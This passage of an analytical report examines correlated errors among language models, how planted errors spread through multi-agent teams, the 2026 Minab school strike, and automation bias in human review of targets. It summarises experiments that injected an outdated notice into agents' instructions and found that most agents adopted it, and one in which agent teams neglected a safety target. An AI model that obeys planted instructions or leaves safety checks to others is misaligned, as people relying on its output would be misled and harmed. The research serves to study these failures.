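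These shared errors limit what any method of combining models can achieve. If all the models are wrong on the same share *β* of questions, a system that selects one of their answers can be right on at most 1 − *β*, however well it selects. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured this limit for 67 models. It found that *β* was close to zero on multiple-choice questions but higher on open-ended mathematics and coding problems, and that estimates based on how often pairs of models fail together understated it by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. The format mattered even when the questions covered the same science, perhaps because at least one model will usually happen to pick the right answer from a list. Intelligence questions such as "what is this building used for?" are open-ended.

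Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two models check the same claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each accepts, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker checker also makes every error the better one makes, both accept 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, and the weaker checker catches only about half of the better one's mistakes, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

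One remedy is to pair models from different developers, but Gorbett and colleagues found that the checkers' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from different families. They tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

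The paper also shows how to find some shared errors without knowing the correct answer. A tester gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test misses cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong statement. For example, a model might say that a convoy is moving north, deny that it is moving south, and still be wrong.

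The experiments used general claims and exam questions, so they do not show how strongly errors correlate between the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that Maven's users now have. But an analyst who gets the same answer from both should give it less weight than two independent opinions.

### Teams of language-model agents

In this research, an agent is a language model with a role, tools and a way to exchange messages with other agents. Developers combine agents into teams in which one might gather facts, another write and a third review. Several experiments in 2026 followed errors through such teams. They used general-knowledge questions and office or software tasks, and none studied a fielded military system. In two of the experiments, the researchers planted the errors.

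*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of an error much like the spread of a disease. Let *β* now be the chance that one message makes its reader adopt the error. If *k* agents repeat the error, the reader adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − *β*)ᵏ. The researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 in teams where agents shared their messages widely. The reader would then adopt the error 37% of the time after one message and 75% of the time after three, even if all three agents got it from the same source.

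Agents may also drop an error. If each does so with probability *δ* per round, an error that few agents hold will grow when

*βρ* > *δ*,

where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents read one another. If five agents all read each other, *ρ* is 4. If a manager exchanges messages with four workers who don't contact each other, it is 2. With *β* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.3, an error grows in the first team, because 0.4 is more than 0.3, and dies out in the second, because 0.2 is less. In a strictly one-way chain *ρ* is zero. An error there moves along without multiplying, so the condition cannot predict whether it will reach the end.

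To test the model, Xie and colleagues put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of a team's first agent. They tried six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer. The estimated *δ* was never above 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it.

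In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that began with the manager reached all the agents, while one that began with a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Correcting the error at step 2 left one round of contaminated work to undo, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. This difference is partly a result of how the damage was measured, because more work has accumulated by the later step.

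These figures probably overstate how far an ordinary error would spread, because the notice was part of the agents' instructions, which developers train them to obey. When the researchers instead put a plain false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, but in 47% for one combination.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared the effect of giving an error to every agent in a team with that of giving it to only one. They ran the same questions with and without a planted error, using three models and six ways of organising a team, including voting, debate and a hierarchy. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the error, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. A team can often outvote or ignore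 one misinformed member, but it has little defence when every member starts from the same false document. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when every agent received one.

The researchers also built a model called REPA, which uses measurements of individual agents to predict how strongly the whole team will react to an error. Suppose the first agent in a simple chain passes on 80% of the error in its input, the second 50% and the third 90%. The final output contains 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, of the original error. If the error can also reach the end by another route, REPA adds that route's contribution.

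REPA ranked conditions by how strongly errors affected the result, and its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. The correlation was 0.47 for a simpler method that left out the individual agents. On ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings, REPA's average correlation was 0.81, but some of its predictions of the size of the effect were far off. REPA is therefore better at ranking arrangements by fragility than at forecasting error rates.

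When the researchers disabled one agent's function, REPA identified the faulty agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at local changes. An agent's output can get much worse because of a fault upstream, so REPA subtracts the inherited part of the decline before identifying the faulty agent.

Chains of agents can also correct errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the earlier answers and wrote a new one. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported content, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The researchers also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next.

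| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected an unsupported claim | 35.2% |
| Weakened one | 19.4% |
| Kept one | 21.3% |
| Made one worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Spoiled or needlessly removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed a claim's meaning | 1.6% |

The chains also lost good material. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain.

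Some of the apparent correction came from switching models. The first agents' average score matches GPT-5.3's average to six decimal places, and the third agents' matches LLaMA-3-70B's. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA always third, so the fall in score partly reflects a difference between the two models. A smaller test with the models in other orders suggests that the chain itself still helped, because GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last.

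Even without a planted error, a team may fail to catch a problem that a single agent would notice. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to find at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to meet both targets. With the most capable model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases found was 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

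Each team had a manager who divided the work among eight programmers. The teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but less on the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. Reviewing one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a shared safety document.

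The experiment used only Claude models. Because the two goals conflicted, a lower safety score partly reflects a choice to save money, not just mistakes. But the result helps explain why adding reviewers may do little to raise a chain's repair rate. An agent that notices a problem may leave it alone because it falls in someone else's part of the work.

### When chains amplify errors and when they correct them

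Xie and colleagues found that errors spread through whole teams, but Jamshidi and colleagues found that later agents removed many of them. The likely reason is that the later agents' training helped them detect some errors but not others. Training data covers photosynthesis extensively, so a model can recognise a false claim about it. It doesn't show whether a particular project has moved to a new data source, and the only document on the subject said that it had. Even among the ten general topics, unsupported content was most common in answers about black holes and the Roman Empire, and least common in those about photosynthesis and DNA.

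Most facts in a targeting chain are local and change over time, such as whether a building at certain coordinates is still a barracks, and general knowledge will not settle them. A second language model that reads the same database entry can correct the grammar of a target summary but probably not an error about the building's use. A new image or a call to someone who knows the street could correct that error. Direct sensor data helped staff in the same way during the false missile warnings of 1980.

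Yu and colleagues found a similar benefit from outside evidence. Giving retrieved documents to one agent, which REPA selected, raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points while using 16% more text. Where the evidence enters also matters, because an error in a shared database or a central summary resembles one that starts with the manager. Checking the database or summary itself prevents many later errors, while catching the error at the end means undoing all the work that depends on it.

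An army could measure the repair rates of its own chain with the same paired method. It would run an exercise twice, once with correct records and once with an error, such as a school listed as a barracks, and note which stage, if any, corrected it.

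## Outdated records and the strike on the Minab school

The United States made a mistake of this kind on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran. At least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were inside. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US target records still listed it as a military site. The Pentagon has not made its investigation public, so most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

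### The number of dead

Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, all identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. An older passage on the same page, written when researchers had confirmed fewer names, gives 152 dead, including 117 children. The prosecutor of Minab County announced 156 deaths in April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Of the students on his list, 73 were boys. The school had separate floors for boys and girls, although many reports call it a girls' school.

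Most of the higher death tolls date from the first weeks after the strike. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore cited Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, a total of 182. The prosecutor said 168 had been the earlier figure for all the dead, so some outlets may have mistaken the total for the number of children. Airwars' figure is the best available because its researchers looked for independent sources for each name, and it differs from the prosecutor's by one.

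### From naval base to school

The change of use was easy to see in satellite images. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a painted sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls turned blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the new wall to 2015 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

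The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, keeps a database of numbered potential targets. One organisation is responsible for keeping each site's record current. Someone familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this one. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings said that the DIA passed the school building to Central Command with a code marking it as a military target, and officers there produced the coordinates for the strike. Sources disagree about what the label said. One told the Post that the record described a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

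According to The New York Times, the record may have stayed wrong partly because the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, and paid less attention to Iran's navy. Analysts had little reason to maintain these records until President Trump made the navy a top target of the war and commanders needed them.

### A note in the wrong system

In 2019, an analyst noted that the site appeared to have changed from a naval facility into a school, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). The analyst entered the note in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database.

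The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported these failures. The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

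Even with a shared database, someone would have had to decide whether the 2019 note was right. Accounts differ on what happened to the note. According to the Los Angeles Times, it never reached the people who used the target list. Senator Kaine (2026), who also signed the July letter, asks the Pentagon why the analyst's concerns "were ignored" and why staff kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Connecting the two systems would have helped if nobody saw the note, but not if a reviewer saw it and kept the old label.

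The age of the satellite images is also a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old, so they dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrances and the play area were already there. A reviewer who studied a 2019 image closely could have seen signs of a school, but each picture by itself showed only a walled building beside a naval base. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare newer photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

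### The checks before launch

A fixed site such as this one is a deliberate target, chosen in advance, so planners have more time to check it than they would a moving vehicle. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software is good at finding small changes that people overlook, but it runs only after a person has noticed that something looks wrong. Nobody has said publicly whether reviewers asked for it at Minab.

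Analysts can also check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command did the vetting. Three people familiar with vetting told The Washington Post that older targets may have missed an updated check because the operation was so large and fast.

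The label could also mislead military lawyers. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that under US doctrine, target data must be current and officers should not rely on an inherited code without validating it. A lawyer then confirms that the target is lawful. But if the lawyer relies on the same outdated classification, even a careful review will approve a strike on a school that is listed as a naval facility. The law of war also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the use of outdated intelligence that US forces did not do so.

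CNN reported in July that commanders had received warnings. Its three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts to reverify outdated intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began. Cohen's later article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

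These warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, and none is reported to have mentioned a school. An age warning can apply to many records. Suppose 800 of 1,000 targets carry one, and eight of the 800 have become civilian sites. Only one flagged record in 100 would then be a civilian site, and a commander might well come to regard the warnings as routine. If he ignored them and approved all the flagged targets, he would still be approving eight strikes on civilian sites.

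The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, whose job was to prevent such deaths, by about 90%, according to Bloomberg's September account of the internal inquiry, as summarised in *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Калинин, 2026) on the Ukrainian news site Focus. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it checked the Minab site before the strike.

After launch, there was almost no chance to correct the mistake. According to Airwars, a teacher who survived told reporters that a second missile hit less than a minute after the first. Other witnesses described three explosions. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missiles, but with so little time between them, the later ones were almost certainly already in flight when the first hit.

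### Human error or AI error

The first reports attributed the mistake to people. Investigators considered whether an AI model or other data-processing software had caused it, but officials told The New York Times on 11 March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was likely. A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists. They said AI would probably not have made this error, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

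The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports part of this view. US aircraft struck the building, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified it as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database upkeep had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. Outdated records, too few analysts and misplaced trust in the CIA's checks were enough to cause the error without any AI.

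According to Klare, the preliminary findings were that someone had added the school to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision. The other reports do not support this. They describe a DIA code that existed before the campaign, and a former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, so it may still have moved an old entry into a new list. Planners also added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post's sources did not know whether the school was among them.

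Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. According to Калинин, Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the inquiry attributed the strike to mistaken intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike.

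The March and September accounts are compatible. The wrong label came from people and an old database, and nothing published suggests that it came from Maven or Claude. Reliance on Maven may still help explain why nobody corrected the label. Just Security had raised this possibility earlier, writing that if Maven imported the DIA's codes without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the error and given it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

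Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight on this question, because they had direct knowledge of the inquiry and spoke six months after the March officials. In March, investigators still did not know why nobody had checked the data. It is unclear how many people "some staff" refers to in the September account, or whether any of them handled this target. It is also unclear how the expectation that Maven would flag old data fits with CNN's report that a platform did flag it. The alerts may have been in a different program, or staff may have expected a more specific warning than one about age.

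Palantir's reply is reasonable where it concerns the data, which the government supplied. But if Central Command's staff thought Maven was checking for contradictions while Palantir thought the staff were, nobody was checking. That would be a flaw in how the whole process was specified, and testing Maven's output against its own requirements could miss it. The contract, the training material and a copy of what the officers saw on their screens would settle much of the dispute, but none of these is public.

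### Faster planning with the same number of analysts

Software that works as designed can still pass an old error to a commander before anyone can check it. Admiral Cooper said in March that AI tools can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Checking by hand whether a building has become a school does not speed up at the same rate.

Suppose a target list has 1,000 old records, ten of which now describe civilian sites, and analysts can recheck 50 records a day and identify every civilian site among them. If planning takes ten days, they will recheck 500 records and find about five of the ten sites. If new software cuts planning to one day, they will recheck 50 records and probably find one site or none. On average, the number of civilian sites left on the list rises from 5 to 9.5, although the software has not changed any records.

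Commanders can avoid this by using the time they save for more checks. The administration spent weeks planning the war, as the U.S. Senate letter points out, and the school was at a fixed location. Maven's speed made so many first-day strikes possible, but people decided to launch them before analysts had finished updating the records. Staffing was also a choice. Retired general Jack Shanahan, a former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

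### What officials have released

The military has published little about the strike. According to Airwars, as of June the military had said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base but had not officially admitted harming civilians. In early July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings.

The investigation seems to have been nearly complete for months. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and in May Cooper told lawmakers that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). An official told CNN that the delay came from a need to look further into failures going back years. Twenty-five senators asked for the full report by 20 July. Trump said that month that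 old intelligence might have been involved, but he also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after 3 November at the earliest. News coverage up to early December gives no sign that the report has been released.

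The secrecy may also have kept the lessons from officers who needed them. According to Cohen, the first two of the three phases of damage assessment had indicated within a week that the United States hit the school. The third phase, a full intelligence review that the DIA usually conducts, had not begun by early July. CNN's sources said that Central Command also restricted access to its interviews with the people involved, which could have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran. A US official disputed part of this criticism, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase. Either way, other outdated records may have stayed in use while investigators studied this one.

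Congress held a hearing on military AI in September, but it added little information about the strike. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* on 16 September that witnesses thought human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs. This was evidently the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir was there to say what Maven had displayed or who had approved the target. Documents submitted for the record included Abraham's article on Lavender but no findings from the Minab investigation.

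### What might have stopped the strike

Any one of several changes might have prevented the strike. The estimates below are judgements based on the press accounts, and the full report could overturn any of them.

| Stage | Single change | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note | Send the note to the target database and suspend the target until someone resolves it | Probably, if nobody had seen the note; perhaps not, if a reviewer had rejected it |
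| Later reviews | Compare a recent image with one from before 2013 | Probably, because the new fence and entrances were visible |
| Nomination | Compare the coordinates with public maps and lists of schools | Probably, but someone would have had to act on the match |
| Vetting | Make it compulsory | Unclear, because analysts may have done it and missed the school |
| Civilian-harm review | Keep the ten-person team | Uncertain, because ten people could not study 1,000 targets closely in a day |
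| Approval | Block every target that has an unresolved age warning | Very likely, if this record had a warning and commanders could not override the block |
| Launch | Wait between missiles | No, but it might have saved some of the people who survived the first hit |

Blocking targets with old records is the surest of these measures because it does not require anyone to recognise a school. It would at least have kept the building off the first day's list. The school's survival through the rest of the war would then have depended on the recheck, and earlier reviewers had looked at the site several times without correcting the record. The block would also have temporarily removed many genuine military targets, which is presumably why commanders went ahead without it.

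The easiest check is against public maps. Just Security says public mapping data already showed the change, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with services such as Google Maps and refer mismatches to a person. This check would miss any place that isn't on those maps, which might include a newly opened school.

Checks that catch many errors can still all miss the same one, so the Minab strike does not show that these checks are usually worthless. Suppose 100 outdated records go through five independent checks, each of which catches half of the errors that reach it. About three records will pass all five, since 100 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 3. If those three records led to strikes, anyone who investigated one of the strikes would find five failures in a row, although each check had worked half the time. To learn how often the checks work, the Pentagon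 would also have to count the schools and clinics that its analysts removed from the list before the war.

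## How well human review catches errors

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong target nominations they reject. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 on the list, while one who relies heavily on the software and catches 30% leaves 70. A human has approved every target on both lists, so approval alone does not show how many errors remain.

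A reviewer's catch rate means little without knowing how many correct nominations the reviewer also rejects. In a list of 900 correct and 100 wrong nominations, rejecting 80% at random would stop 80 of the errors on average. It would also leave only 180 correct nominations alongside the 20 remaining errors, so 10% of the list would still be wrong. A reviewer who stops the same 80 errors but rejects only 5% of the correct nominations passes 855 correct ones and 20 wrong ones, which reduces the error rate to 2.3%.

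Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer errors. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a program's advice even when they have good reason to think it reliable. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. Most military experiments test only for errors of commission, so they show little about how often reviewers would notice something the software missed.

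### Two reviewers at one screen

A second reviewer looks like an easy remedy. If two reviewers each caught 30% of the errors independently, 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 errors would remain. But suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong nominations look right on the screen, perhaps because it shows an outdated label or the wrong owner of a phone. Each reviewer catches three-quarters of the other 40, or 30 in all. After both have looked,

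60 + 40 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5

errors remain on average, and a hundred more reviewers could not bring the number below 60. Someone with a fresh image of each site might catch some of those 60, even if she were less careful than the others.

Most commanders now see the battle only through screens. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an article about the work of former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, argues that a commander is not really an independent check if the machine supplies all the data for the decision.

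### What lowers the catch rate

As the number of targets rises, reviewers have less time to check each one. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. An analyst who works 250 days a year could spend two and a half days on each target in the human-led process, but less than ten minutes on each of the AI system's targets in an eight-hour shift.

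Reviewers also defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An officer who receives a label and a confidence score, but not the image or intercepted call behind them, has little to check the label against.

Reviewers miss some errors because the errors match what they already believe. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a civilian with a disability whose gait was missing from the training data. A reviewer who also finds the gait suspicious is likely to miss the mistake.

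Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argues in Military Times that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators who only approve a machine's actions eventually lose the ability to supervise it. One of his examples is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose operators got used to dismissing its error messages.

More accurate software can make reviewers worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose developers cut wrong nominations from 100 to 40 per 1,000, but reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 30% of them instead of 80%. The final list will then contain 28 errors, up from 20.

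### Friend or enemy aircraft

In the largest military experiment on automation bias, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants had to compare the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features obscured. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

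How often people switched depended on their background in AI, measured by their combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Participants also switched more often when the task was harder. Those who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

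These figures combine good changes of answer with bad ones and include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer, so they don't measure how often participants caught errors in the advice. A participant who never changed their answer would have avoided every error in the advice while keeping all of their own.

In 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as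 practice scores, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make under-trust much more common than over-trust. These figures are probably too high. The researchers defined following the advice as switching to it, so a participant who kept the same answer after correct advice counted as rejecting it. The total for the cadets is 516 rounds, close to the number of easier rounds that should have included any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which cadets were already right and had no reason to switch.

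It is also unclear why the cadets did better when the advice was wrong. West Point teaches them about AI, but they were also better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice compared with 52% for the public. They also took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

### When people defer and when they refuse

Other experiments have found much more deference. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot also gave an opinion, which was random, though the participants did not know this.

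When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8%, not much better than chance. Those who reversed their answer had been less confident, averaging 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time and became more confident in it, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

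Radiologists also make more mistakes in their own specialty when they are given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If military reviewers performed like this, inexperienced reviewers would miss 80 of 100 wrong nominations and very experienced ones would miss about 55.

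In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of computer-vision software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, although a sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect.

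| Experiment | Could people check the advice? | What they knew about its reliability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the symbol had gone | The robot said it could be wrong | They reversed 58% of the answers that it disputed |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Yes, but reading a mammogram takes judgement | The first ten suggestions were right | With wrong advice, 20% to 46% of ratings were correct |
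| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the easier rounds | The AI was well tested or still in testing | Wrong advice changed about 8% of cadets' answers |
| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, the object was on the screen | The labels could be wrong | Labels had no significant effect |

The experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but people seem to defer most when they cannot check the advice or have just come to trust the system. A warning was not enough to protect Holbrook's participants, who no longer had any evidence of their own to consult. An officer who reviews a target from a database label is in a similar position.

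High stakes can make people more reluctant to follow software. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a real targeting system for two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but that this is a single study with clear limitations.

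As a reader of the Schneier post pointed out, the result is hard to reconcile with reports of 20-second reviews of Lavender's targets. But participants in an experiment have no queue of other targets waiting and no superior demanding more. The published summaries also report how willing participants were to approve strikes, but not how well they distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. General reluctance to approve strikes stops some wrong ones, but so does rejecting recommendations at random.

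Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a large language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Another randomised study found the opposite error, with physicians following a language model even when it was wrong.

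In war, rejecting a system's correct advice can be as deadly as following its mistakes. According to Kahn and colleagues, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of an airliner. The example is ambiguous, because the crew may have misread the display rather than distrusted it.

### What officers trust, and how far advice moves them

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios in which the Army used a new AI system in a large war, and rated their trust in the system. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the system's purpose, its precision and who regulated it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with the highest. Officers also trusted AI more when humans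 kept some control, when international rules governed it, and when it gathered intelligence rather than carried out strikes.

The officers' preferences are sensible, but the survey had no right answers, so it could not measure whether they would catch an error. They may also check a system less if its higher precision makes them trust it more.

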